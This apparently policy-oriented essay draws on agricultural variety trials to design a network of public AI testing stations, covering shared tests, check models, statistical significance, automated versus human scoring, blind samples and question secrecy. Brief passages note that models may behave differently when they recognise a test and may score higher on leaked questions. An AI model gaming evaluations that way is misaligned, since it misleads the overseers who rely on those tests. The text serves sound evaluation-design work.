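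A station must work with a partner to use this part of its federal money, but it can choose the partner and the subject. Under the U.S. Code, the partner can be another state's station, the US Department of Agriculture's research service, or any college or university. One partner is enough, so two neighbouring stations could satisfy the rule without contributing to any national project. Each state receives its own share of the fund, so a station that joins a project can pay for its part of the work.

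To start a joint project, a committee of researchers from several land-grant universities writes a plan. The plan needs approval from USDA and the association of station directors in their region, according to Iowa State University's *Multistate FAQs*. Guidelines from NIMSS, the online system that stations use to manage joint projects, also require at least three scientists from the same or a closely related field to review the plan before the project spends federal money. USDA then reviews the projects and their budgets every year.

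NIMSS (2018) lists a project on conserving and using plant genetic resources. It ran for five years from October 2017 and involved stations in 18 states. Directors in the north central region sponsored it, but the members included Hawaii, New Jersey and Texas, because any station may join another region's project.

Institutions face little competition for the money. In 2019 there were 57 eligible institutions, 57 applications and 57 awards. In 2024 all 56 applicants received money. A dull joint project is therefore unlikely to lose its funding to a better one.

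An AI testing network could copy the rule about money, but it would need a faster way to approve the work. A five-year plan is reasonable for a collection of seeds, but a committee that had to approve a new plan for every frontier model would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. The stations would have to agree on a protocol in advance and apply it to each new release.

### Growing one another's lines

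Plant breeders also cooperate through USDA's uniform regional tests. A soybean breeder with a promising new line, for example, may have land in only one state and may not know how the line will do elsewhere. In a uniform test, breeders at many stations grow the same lines and pool their results.

Suppose ten breeders have five new lines each. A breeder working alone grows five lines at one site. If they all exchange seed, each grows all 50 lines at home and learns how their own five did at ten sites. Each breeder has more plots to grow but doesn't have to run nine distant fields, so they have a good reason to cooperate even without a federal rule.

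The stations use the same list of lines and the same basic method, but each chooses its own field and looks after the crop. The university that bred a line decides whether to release it.

AI stations can all buy access to the same model, so they would divide the work by exchanging questions. A station that contributes 60 questions to a shared set of 300 gets 240 that it didn't have to write.

### Duplication and gaps

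About three-quarters of the Hatch money comes with no requirement to collaborate. In 2019 that money supported 4,513 active projects, and roughly 1,000 new ones start each year. The host university reviews each project's scientific merit, and USDA staff check that it follows the programme's rules. Two stations could therefore begin similar projects without breaking any rule, although a public database lets researchers check for overlap first.

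Some overlap between crop trials is useful because soil and weather differ from state to state. If two AI stations independently wrote the same benchmark on tax law, the extra spending would bring less benefit.

Gaps are harder to notice than duplication because nobody reports a test that didn't happen. When the University of Illinois dropped its trial of corn planted after corn, no rule required a neighbouring state to take it over. The multistate fund supports joint projects that researchers propose, but it does not assign subjects that all of them have neglected.

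### How the AI institutes shared the work

In their three published joint exercises, the members of the international network of AI institutes divided the work differently each time.

In the pilot, the US, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension between October and November 2024. Their technical staff met every week. When their mathematics scores differed, they shared code and records of the model's answers until they found the cause, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Only the US institute ran a third test, which covered 14 languages.

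By February 2025 the network's testing had become more centralised. Singapore ran the safety tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes checked answers in languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Britain ran both cybersecurity tests, including one France had written, which produced 130,000 answers. All the institutes analysed the cybersecurity results with the same software, which saved time, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

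The institutes chose languages partly for variety and partly because they had fluent speakers available. This is a sensible way to share work, but it left out Spanish and Arabic. The July exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay, but still did not include Spanish or Arabic. A network that divides work by its members' existing skills will tend to leave such gaps, and someone has to be responsible for filling them.

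In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore again ran the main tests, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, and France supplied 13 from an existing benchmark. France also tried a different scoring method on a model it ran itself, and Korea tested how a model's size and settings affected its behaviour.

For cybersecurity, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the same two benchmarks on the same two models. Seah and colleagues report that all three began with ten attempts at each task, the same limit on the amount of text a model could process, and the same software tools. Each institute then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results, and Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse them. The United States did not take part, but the exercise used the US institute's version of one benchmark.

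The cybersecurity work is the closest that AI institutes have come to a common core with local additions. But the additions were only changes to the settings, and none of the three institutes used this part of the exercise to investigate a risk particular to its own country.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority in these exercises. Design authority is control over what the evaluators test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the tests need.

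Design authority has two levels. An institute with authority over the framework decides what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse the results. An institute with authority over content supplies tasks or languages within rules set by someone else. Kenya had some authority over content because it supplied fraud tasks, but Singapore's scoring rules still applied to those tasks.

In their study of African projects, Adan and colleagues judged who controlled the infrastructure by asking whether a provider could take it away. They treated a grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasted, but treated free computing credits that a company could withdraw as only partly under the evaluator's control.

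One coding of the joint exercises sorts the ten institutes into six groups. An institute counted as adding to the design if it contributed something new, such as tasks or its own variation of the tests.

| Documented part in the three exercises | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led all three and ran models in each | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Led one and ran models in it | United States, Japan |
| Never led, but ran models and added to the design | Australia (both in two exercises), France (models in one, design in two), South Korea (both in one) |
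| Ran models in one, without adding to the design | EU AI Office |
| Added to the design of one, without running models | Kenya |
| Did neither, but translated, labelled and analysed | Canada |

Kenya designed tasks that Singapore ran, while the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Four institutes that did not lead the July 2025 exercise contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya was the only one of them with no documented model run.

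The difference would matter, for example, if Kenya's staff thought their ten fraud tasks were too easy and wanted to try harder ones on the latest model. The published records give Kenya no right to ask Singapore for another run. France could have repeated its variation whenever it liked, because it had run the model itself.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise lead at least one category of tests, including the scoring. They also want each participant to have its own computing resources and direct access to the models. Each should be free to publish separately and reuse the tests afterwards. An agricultural station in a multistate project already has much of this, because it has its own funding and plants its own plots.

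There is a reasonable case for letting institutes specialise. A Farsi speaker at Canada's institute may contribute more by reading answers than by installing test software that already works in Singapore. The exercises were also meant to improve methods rather than to give every country a laboratory. Specialising becomes a problem mainly when a participant disagrees with the lead institute and cannot rerun the test.

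### What the documents leave out

Published reports only partly show who did what. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven institutes are unknown. Adan and colleagues treat a missing role as unreported rather than absent, and they warn that a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models.

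Official accounts differ about who led the July 2025 exercise. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain, and the coding follows them. But the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also names Japan, which has no documented model run in that exercise. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the pattern that leading institutes also ran the models.

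The need for developers' permission explains little about which institutes ran the models, because most of the models in the main tests were open and anyone with suitable computers could download and run them. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the institutes' staff, which should show whether money, skills or convenience kept Kenya and Canada from running the models.

### Joint work since July 2025

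Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none by the whole network. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes one that Korea and Singapore completed together. The two institutes agreed on 11 everyday office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund, and checked whether three models leaked private data in them. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model in its own software environment, for a total of 660 runs.

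Both institutes helped design the test and ran models, so neither depended on the other to produce a result. Their scores differed considerably, but both ranked the three models in the same order. The institutes had accepted some differences in their software because these could show how much a result depended on the set-up.

The wider network has meanwhile concentrated on guidance. The US institute hosted a meeting on evaluation practice in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). Members met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document. Three institutes also each wrote about one open question, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about priorities when resources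 are short.

Agreed methods should make a future exercise easier, but they give a buyer no information about a particular new model. Joint exercises that depend on each institute volunteering its staff can also stop for a year or more, which a network with a duty to test every major release could not do.

### Three ways to divide the work

A public testing network could let one hub run everything, give each station its own speciality, or have stations repeat a common core of tests and add local ones.

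The smaller network from the previous section has five stations with eight technical staff each. If five developers each release four models a year, the stations together have about 90 weeks of staff time for each release. If each test, including the common core, takes six weeks of staff time, the network can run 15 tests per release.

| Arrangement | Different tests per release | Who chooses them | Closest example |
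|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 15 | The hub | Singapore's language tests in February 2025 |
| Specialised stations | 15 | Each station, within its subject | Tractor stations that test the models built in their own country |
| Common core at all five stations | 11 | All stations choose the core, each chooses the rest | The cybersecurity tests of July 2025 |
| Common core at three stations | 13 | The same | None yet |

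The hub assigns all its staff to the same 15 tests and needs only one working copy of the software. It could employ the best specialists in one place. But the other stations would have no way to check its results, and they would be in Kenya's position if they wanted a test that the hub considered unimportant.

Specialised stations can learn a subject thoroughly. A station that studied only fraud could collect real cases from police and banks, and its tests would probably be better than a general laboratory's. But a developer would then have only one station's fraud result to challenge or suppress, and if that station's scoring was wrong, no other station would have the data to show it.

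Suppose each station independently has a 10% chance of missing a release, perhaps because a developer closed its account or two people resigned. A network with one hub would publish nothing about one release in ten. With five specialised stations, at least one subject would go untested in 41% of releases. If three stations ran the same core tests, all three would miss one release in a thousand, though some local tests would still be lost.

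Running the core tests at three of the five stations is enough to catch a software fault or a dishonest report. If two stations agree and the third doesn't, the search for the cause can start at the third. Using three stations instead of five also leaves time for two more local tests per release.

### One model release

In a hypothetical round, a developer releases a new model on 1 March. The stations have already published the core tests' methods and settings, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the scores. Three stations are due to run the core tests this time, and the other two will run only local tests. Each station uses its own account with the developer.

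The core has 300 tasks. Each of the three stations gives both the new model and the check, an older model, five attempts at every task, for a total of 3,000 runs per station. If a run costs $4, the core costs each station $12,000 per release. Doing this for all 20 releases in a year would cost a station $240,000, most of the computing budget in the smaller network. Taking turns reduces each station's yearly cost to $144,000.

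By 5 March the three stations have scores for the check. Two get 71% and 72%, close to the check's usual result, but the third gets 64%. The check has not changed, so the third station looks for a fault in its own setup. It compares its records with the others' and finds that its software cut off long answers. It corrects the setting and starts again, and all three stations have scores for the new model by 15 March.

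Meanwhile the five stations run their local tests. One in a farming state asks the model 150 questions about pesticide rules, and 12 of the answers include a legal exemption that doesn't exist. That could lead a farmer to break the law, so another station repeats the test and gets a similar number. The second station can do this quickly because the stations exchanged their questions and marking guides before the release.

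On 22 March the stations send the developer their findings and give it a week to point out errors. They publish on 29 March whether or not the developer agrees. They present the core scores together, showing each station's result, and publish the pesticide findings under the name of the station that designed the test. The shared office maintains the software but has no power to approve or delay a local result.

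Some local tests should later become part of the core. If models make the same mistakes on several states' pesticide rules, the stations could add a set of questions about such rules to the core the following year and drop core tasks that every model now passes. They should also publish a list of subjects that nobody tested, so that readers can at least see which languages or risks are missing.

Stations would be tempted to neglect the core because a local discovery brings more attention than the third run of a shared test. A rule like the one for Hatch funds, reserving a quarter of the stations' federal money for joint work, would help. With three stations taking part each time, the core uses three of the network's 15 tests, or 20% of the staff time. The reserved money would cover this and leave some for writing new tasks if the states matched it.

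## Making results comparable

In 2021 the best early hybrid at Oelwein, in north-eastern Iowa, yielded 229.9 bushels an acre, less than the average of 239.9 in the same trial at Sheldon, in the north-west, where the field was more productive (Iowa Crop Improvement Association, *Iowa's Official Variety Trials*, 2021). Comparing scores from two AI testing stations can mislead in the same way if one station has easier tasks, a more lenient scorer or better software.

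### Comparing through a check

Crop scientists can deal with this problem by growing the same reference variety, called a check, in every field. They compare each new variety with the check growing beside it. Soil quality should affect both yields similarly, so the gap between them should stay about the same.

Suppose station A gives model X 62 points and the check 50, while station B gives model Y 66 points and the check 57. Y has the higher raw score. But the check is the same model at both stations and did 7 points better at B, so B's test seems to be easier. To allow for this, readers can compare each model's lead over the check:

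X's advantage = (62 − 50) − (66 − 57) = 3

X is now ahead, but only slightly. Each of the four scores has a standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, such as the luck of which questions the station asked. If each standard error is 2 points and the errors are unrelated, then

standard error of X's advantage = √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4

Two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more, in either direction, about 45% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

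Using a check adds error to the comparison, because the check's own two scores also contain errors. The raw gap between X and Y has a standard error of only about 2.8. If stations typically differ by less than 2.8 points, comparing the raw scores will be more accurate, on average, than using the check.

The stations could also have used the same four tests to each test both X and Y. Each would then have measured the gap directly, and the average of their two results would have had a standard error of 2 instead of 4. Ohio gets this benefit by making companies enter each hybrid at every site in a region. A check is most useful when nobody can test two products side by side, for example when a developer has withdrawn last year's model. The check should be a model that stations can download and keep.

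### Gaps that could be luck

Ohio sets its least significant difference (LSD) so that two equally good hybrids would differ by that much only about one time in ten. For early hybrids in south-western and central Ohio in 2025, Minyo and colleagues give LSDs of 14.9 to 17.9 bushels at single sites and 9.7 for the average of the four sites. The best of the 62 hybrids averaged 286.9 bushels, but 12 others were within 9.7 bushels of it, so the trial cannot reliably show that it was better than those 12.

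For an average over several sites, the formula needs an extra term:

LSD = t × √(2(g² / n + s² / (nr)))

where n is the number of sites and g measures how much a hybrid's advantage or disadvantage varies from site to site. As before, s is the typical variation between plots, r is the number of plots at each site, and t depends on how strict the standard is.

In Iowa's northern trial of early hybrids in 2021, most of the uncertainty came from hybrids doing relatively well at some sites and badly at others (g), rather than from variation between plots (s). Each hybrid grew in four plots at each of five sites, and the LSD for the average was 9.1 bushels. Judging by the LSDs at the single sites, variation between plots alone would have produced an LSD of only about 4.3. Doubling the number of sites would have reduced the LSD to about 6.4, compared with about 8.6 for doubling the number of plots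 at each site.

The same reasoning applies to AI tests, with tasks in place of sites and repeated attempts in place of plots. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time, and half of the variation in its results comes from some tasks being harder than others. With 300 tasks, one attempt at each gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Five attempts per task reduce it to 2.2, and ten reduce it only to 2.1. One attempt at each of 600 tasks would reduce it to 2.0 and use much less computing than ten attempts at each of 300.

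Iowa's LSD is also less strict than Ohio's, because the difference between two equal hybrids would exceed it one time in four. Iowa's threshold of 9.1 would be about 13 by Ohio's standard. The comparison of X and Y has an LSD of 6.6 points by Ohio's standard and 4.6 by Iowa's, so a 3-point advantage is below both. A network should choose one standard and state it in every table.

How many questions would make a 3-point advantage convincing? For a test with q questions and a success rate of p,

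standard error = 100 × √(p(1 − p) / q)

A standard error of 2 points requires about 600 questions when the score is near 60%. To meet Ohio's standard with a 3-point gap, the stations would need about 2,900 questions for each of the four scores. They could use fewer if they gave the model and the check the same questions, because some of the random variation from the choice of questions would cancel out.

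Even a gap larger than the LSD may be due to chance. Minyo and colleagues say they are 90% confident that such a difference is real, but the 10% error rate applies only to pairs of hybrids that are actually equal. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs are equal, and the trial detects 12 of the 20 real differences. It will also flag about 8 of the 80 equal pairs, so only 60% of the differences it finds will be real.

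### When some results are missing

The hybrid Titan Pro 26-00 has results from only three of the five sites in that Iowa trial. Its simple average was 213.5 bushels, which would have put it 18th of the 32 hybrids. But the missing sites included Oelwein, which had the lowest yields, so the simple average overstates how well it did relative to the other hybrids.

Iowa Crop Improvement Association corrects for this with least-squares means, which estimate what each hybrid would have averaged if it had results from every site. When only one hybrid has missing results, the calculation is simple:

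adjusted mean = average of all sites + (hybrid's average − average of the sites where it has results)

The average hybrid yielded 213.7 bushels across all five sites and 218.5 at the three where Titan Pro 26-00 had results. Its adjusted mean is therefore 213.7 + (213.5 − 218.5) = 208.7, which matches the published figure and ranks it 25th. When many results are missing, a computer estimates values for all the hybrids and sites together by minimizing the squared errors.

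The same method can link different years. Fifteen of those 32 hybrids had also grown in northern Iowa in 2020, so comparing their results across the two years shows how much better or worse the growing season was. Using fifteen hybrids is safer than relying on one check, which might do unusually badly in a dry year. In 2020 a derecho, a widespread and violent windstorm, damaged several sites in central Iowa so badly that the organisers discarded them. They still published two-year averages for that district, using least-squares means.

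An AI network could use this method when a station loses access to a model halfway through a test. But an adjusted mean is partly a guess. The one for Titan Pro 26-00 assumes that the hybrid would have yielded about 5 bushels less than average at Oelwein, where actual yields ranged from about 151 to 230. The method also assumes that the reason results are missing is unrelated to performance. If a developer closes a station's account because the model is doing badly, a mean adjusted from the earlier tasks will be too high.

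### When a station does not shift every model equally

Both checks and least-squares means rely on a simple description of a score:

score = model's ability + station's effect + chance error

This assumes that a station raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The check cannot correct a fault that mostly affects another model. Suppose station B's software cuts off long answers, which lowers Y's score by 8 points but the check's by only 1. Without the fault, Y would have scored 74 and the check 58. That lead of 16 would have put Y 4 points ahead of X instead of 3 behind.

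AI institutes ran cybersecurity tests together in July 2025. For these tests, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two models, which they call E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They changed one setting at a time to see how it affected the scores.

One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set, InterCode, fell by about 39%. Model F's scores hardly changed. If one station used the low temperature and another the high one, with F as the check, E would seem much weaker at the second station. (The report's closing advice swaps the two models' names, but its detailed analyses agree that E was the one that declined.)

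Even at the same temperature, E and F ran under different settings, because the testers had set only F to ignore very unlikely words. This probably explains why a high temperature harmed E more. Standardising only the temperature would not have removed this difference.

The difficulty of the tasks can also change the gap. In one comparison, E succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at InterCode and F on 56.5%, a lead of 11 points. On Cybench, a harder set, they scored 10.5% and 8.2%, a lead of 2.3 points. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) reduces this discrepancy but doesn't remove it. E's odds were about 1.6 times F's on InterCode and 1.3 times on Cybench. Stations should therefore compare leads over the check only when they have used the same tasks, or tasks of similar difficulty.

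Faults in the test environment did not affect the models equally either. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The keyword search was crude, and a more capable model might have worked around many of the faults. Still, a station that never reads the records of failed attempts could blame a model for failures that the station's own faulty software caused.

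### Which settings mattered

Other settings made less difference than the testers had expected. The British institute used its statistical software, HiBayES, to jointly estimate the effects of the model, the tasks and all the settings, much as Iowa's method does for hybrids and sites. The set of tasks had the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing one software tool had no statistically significant effect.

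That result is reassuring, but the changes were mild. When the testers removed the Python tool, the models often ran the same code through another tool. Without the Python tool, Model E used about 13 times as much text on InterCode, and Model F about 120 times as much. A table of success rates alone would not show a buyer this extra cost.

E's measured lead on InterCode also varied with the instructions. It was 11 points with the original instructions, 6.4 when the testers asked for more explicit reasoning, and 12 when they added a worked example. E stayed ahead each time, so readers can trust the order of the two models more than the size of the gap.

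The testers also doubled the amount of text that a model could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but this produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, mostly because it was repeating itself without making progress. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hold back a more capable model. Limits that seemed high enough in 2025 therefore need rechecking for the models of late 2026.

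A single attempt proved unreliable. Of the 79 InterCode puzzles, Model F solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The testers suggest running a few sample tasks first to find the best settings for each model, so that each is tested at its best. But a station that spends a week tuning one model and an hour tuning another will favour the first. The network should set the same tuning budget for every model and keep the tuning tasks out of the scored test.

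### Human and automated scorers

In the multilingual exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, an AI scorer disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common cause was that the scorer accepted answers that gave a disclaimer and then harmful information.

These percentages can hide serious weaknesses. Japan's institute published a detailed comparison for two models, each of which had answered the same 400 prompts:

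| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans judged unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the AI scorer | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, missed by the AI scorer | 40 | 19 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The scorer agreed with the humans on 95% of Model 2's answers, yet it missed 19 of the 30 bad ones. Agreement was high mainly because most answers were acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

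kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By this measure, the scorer did worse on Model 2 than on Model 1, although its simple agreement was higher on Model 2. The scorer's misses also made the gap between the models look smaller. Humans found 12.75 percentage points more unacceptable answers from Model 1 than from Model 2, but the scorer found only 7.5 points more.

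*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a similar average kappa of 0.63 across languages. Eighteen bilingual reviewers checked 3,000 answers that the AI model GPT-4o had scored. Counting near misses as partial agreement raised the overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, so borderline answers seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

Everything the scorer flagged in the Japanese set was also unacceptable to the humans, so it could still save work. A station could accept its flags and have people read a random sample of the answers it passed. The corrected rate of unacceptable answers would be

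corrected rate = f + (1 − f) × m

where f is the share of answers that the scorer flags and m is the share of the sampled passes that people judge unacceptable. For Model 1, f is 10.25% and m would be about 11%, giving a corrected rate of about 20%. Reading 100 of the 359 passed answers would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 3 points.

Scoring agents is harder, because the scorer has to follow a long series of actions. In the July 2025 exercise, one AI scorer disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the highest rates generally in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers found rates of about 38% and 42% in Kiswahili. In the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary chat, Kiswahili was one of the four languages with disagreement of 5% or less. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but a station still can't assume that a scorer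 that works for chat will work for agents.

In one task, an agent had to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. Humans judged that the agents carried out the harmful request in both English and Telugu. One AI scorer marked this as a failure in English but a pass in Telugu. The scorer's developer says it supports only English, so its mistake in Telugu is not very surprising.

English scores could be wrong too. On 25 harmless English requests that tested whether the agent would cause harm by accident, Japan's human reviewers passed one model 68% of the time and the other 28%. An AI scorer gave them 68% and 72%, which reversed their order. If the second model had been the reference for comparison, the first would have scored 40 points above it with human scoring and 4 points below it with automated scoring.

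Even disagreement rates need a shared definition. The overall figures exclude tasks that humans marked as impossible to assess. Australia's analysis of Mandarin reports much higher rates, up to 65%, but attributes some of the disagreement to such tasks, so its figures may not be comparable with the rest.

Human reviewers need safeguards as well. In the multilingual exercise, they could see which model wrote an answer and how the AI scorer rated it. Japan's institute recommended hiding both. The organisers of the July exercise then kept the AI scores on a separate sheet so that reviewers would be less likely to copy them.

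### When the same score means different things

Translation can change a question without anyone noticing. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". In another prompt, the translator turned the English word "Hello" into the Malay "Helo", and the model refused to translate "Helo" into Spanish because it is not an English word. The responses to these prompts are weak evidence of how safe the model is in Malay.

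An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but failed to finish it, partly because the translated tools broke. The reviewers expect these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. The overall pass rate also counted both refusals of harmful requests and completions of harmless ones. France's institute recommended reporting each kind of task separately, which would show whether a model was cautious or bad at the work.

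Small differences between languages may be due to chance. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language. Across both models, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 37% in Hindi. Even if every result were independent, the least significant difference by Ohio's standard would be about 6 points, so the exercise provides little evidence that the agents were less safe in Hindi.

### The model or the product?

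Ohio's trials test the combined effect of a seed's genetics and its coating. Osler Ortez, who supervises the corn trial, told Ehmke that seed treatments have contributed to better germination there, so some of the improvement farmers see in new hybrids may come from the coating rather than breeding. Ohio applies the same soil insecticide to every corn plot, which probably reduces the advantage of insecticide-coated seed, but fungicide coatings can still affect the results.

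Testers face a similar choice about planting density. Ohio lets each company choose the density for its hybrids, and the early hybrids in the regional trial described above had between 28,800 and 36,800 plants an acre. Iowa planted every hybrid at 34,500 kernels an acre in 2021. Ohio's rule shows how a hybrid performs when the farmer follows the company's advice. Iowa's rule treats every hybrid equally, but it may disadvantage a hybrid bred for thinner planting.

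An AI station has to make the same choice about the harness. Suppose the stations test X and Y again, first with a common harness and then in the products that the developers sell:

| | Common harness | Developer's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 62 | 68 |
| Model Y | 59 | 73 |

X does better with the common harness, but Y does better as a product. A school that wants a ready-made assistant should look at the product column, while a software company that plans to build its own tools around a model will learn more from the common-harness column. The station would mislead one of these buyers if it published only one column.

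Kalkar and colleagues would attach every finding to a particular version and use of a model, never to a developer or a whole family of models. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise advertise an old score for a new product. The record would list the components, the outside tools, the permitted uses and anything the evaluators did not examine. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another setting. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish a test's technical quality from how well it fits the setting where people will use the model.

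Most buyers would have no evidence if this principle were applied too strictly, because few use a model exactly as the station did. Buyers can still learn from the station's results, as farmers learn from trials in other people's fields, but they should trust a result less when their own use is very different.

The stations should therefore run all the core tasks with the common harness, and a smaller set of perhaps 100 in the product as sold. They should also publish the cost of each test, because a product that scores 5 points higher by using ten times as much computing may not be worth the extra money.

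### Blind samples

In the hypothetical model release described earlier, one station found a fault in its software because it knew the check's usual score. A careless station with the same knowledge could be tempted to adjust its software until the check gave its usual score, without finding out how the fault affected other models' scores.

Medical and chemical laboratories guard against this with proficiency testing. An organiser prepares identical samples, such as blood serum with a known amount of glucose, and sends them to every laboratory without revealing the answer. American medical laboratories must treat these samples like those of patients and may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline. The organiser often gives each laboratory a score,

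z = (x − v) / d

where x is the laboratory's result, v is the accepted value and d is the organiser's standard allowance for error. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score beyond 3 in either direction calls for action.

A testing network would need two kinds of sample, because a station can make mistakes in running a model or in judging its answers. To test how stations run models, the shared office could host a downloadable model under a code name and ask every station to run it on the core tasks. Suppose five stations report 70, 71, 72, 73 and 64. If the accepted value is the median, 71, and d is 2 points, the last station's z is −3.5. The office should sometimes alter the model slightly, so that stations can't recognise it and report the score they expect.

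If the office hosted only test samples, every station would know when it was being tested. To hide the samples, the office should host some of the ordinary downloadable models in the same way, also under code names.

To test scoring, the office could slip 200 saved answers in each language into a station's normal work. At least two fluent readers would already have judged each answer separately and agreed. About half the answers should be unacceptable, because a random 100 of Model 2's Japanese answers would include only about eight unacceptable ones, too few to show reliably whether a scorer misses half of them. With 100 unacceptable answers, the station could measure the share it misses with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

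Using both samples would help locate a fault. A station that judges the saved answers well but gets an odd score for the hosted model probably has a problem with its harness. If a station judges the English answers well but the Telugu ones badly, it needs better Telugu scoring.

The median is a poor guide if most stations make the same mistake, so some samples should have answers that do not depend on opinion. For example, the record of an agent's actions can show whether it sent money to a thief, regardless of what the agent wrote afterwards.

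These checks would not cost much. At the $4 a run assumed earlier, five attempts at each of 300 tasks would cost each station $6,000, or $24,000 a year with a round every three months. The network should publish every station's z scores beside its ordinary results. A station with a score beyond 3 should find the cause, rerun any recent tests the fault could have affected, and publish the corrected scores with the old ones.

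## Security, speed and skilled staff

Stations that check one another's work have to share test questions and records of the models' answers, so each new station is another place where this material can leak. Suppose each station has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year. If these risks are unrelated, the chance of at least one leak a year is 4% with two stations, nearly 10% with five and about 64% with 50. Small stations may also be easier targets, because few could afford their own security team.

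What a thief could take depends on how the station reaches the model. A station that only sends questions to the developer's computers never holds the model's weights, so nobody can steal them there. A thief could still take unpublished findings, such as a method that defeats the model's safeguards.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how deeper access adds to the risk. An evaluator who can see the probability a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think such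 leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries could probably deal with them, though they are also arguing for more access.

Those safeguards are fairly ordinary and include accounts that expire automatically, background checks, escorts for visitors, reading rooms at the company's offices and a log of every file that an evaluator opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that licenses verifiers, or a contractor it trusts, to inspect the verifiers' security and vet their staff. A verifier that mishandled secrets could lose its licence.

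A university could probably meet these requirements at one site, but meeting them at every site would mean paying for the same vetting and secure rooms several times. Developers would also have to help, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may not have enough experienced staff to supervise outsiders. Five stations each working with the same five developers would need 25 separate arrangements.

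### Keeping questions secret

A leaked question loses its value even if no model could answer it before. Esposito and Zhang express a question's power to distinguish between the best models as

power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ is largest when the question is about as difficult as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0, when developers could not have prepared for the question, to 1, when it is completely predictable. A question with an exposure of 0.5 has lost half its power.

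This is why Esposito and Zhang would keep live questions secret. Readers can still check how a station writes, reviews and scores its tests without seeing next month's tasks.

A station that buys access to a model sends its questions to the company it is testing. The developer may promise not to train on them, but the station has no way to check. Even a single testing laboratory would expose its questions this way, so keeping the network small would not prevent it. The questions need to be replaced regularly whatever the network's size.

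Suppose the network retires 60 of its 300 core questions after each of 20 releases a year. It then needs 1,200 new questions a year. If a good question takes an expert one day to write and check, the work would occupy five or six people full-time.

A network can still limit the damage from a leak at one site. Each station could share its local questions with one partner instead of every other station. A thief who broke into one of five stations would get the core questions and two sets of local ones, but not the other three.

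Keeping some questions unused would help reveal leaks. Suppose a model scores 74% on 300 old questions and 66% on 300 new ones of similar difficulty. The 8-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the station should suspect the model has seen some of the old questions. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Testing in days

In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside testers of the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, had only a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

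The difference is large for a small station. In one week, eight technical staff can do eight staff-weeks of work, enough for one of the tests in the earlier example, which took six staff-weeks each. In 20 business days, they could do five tests.

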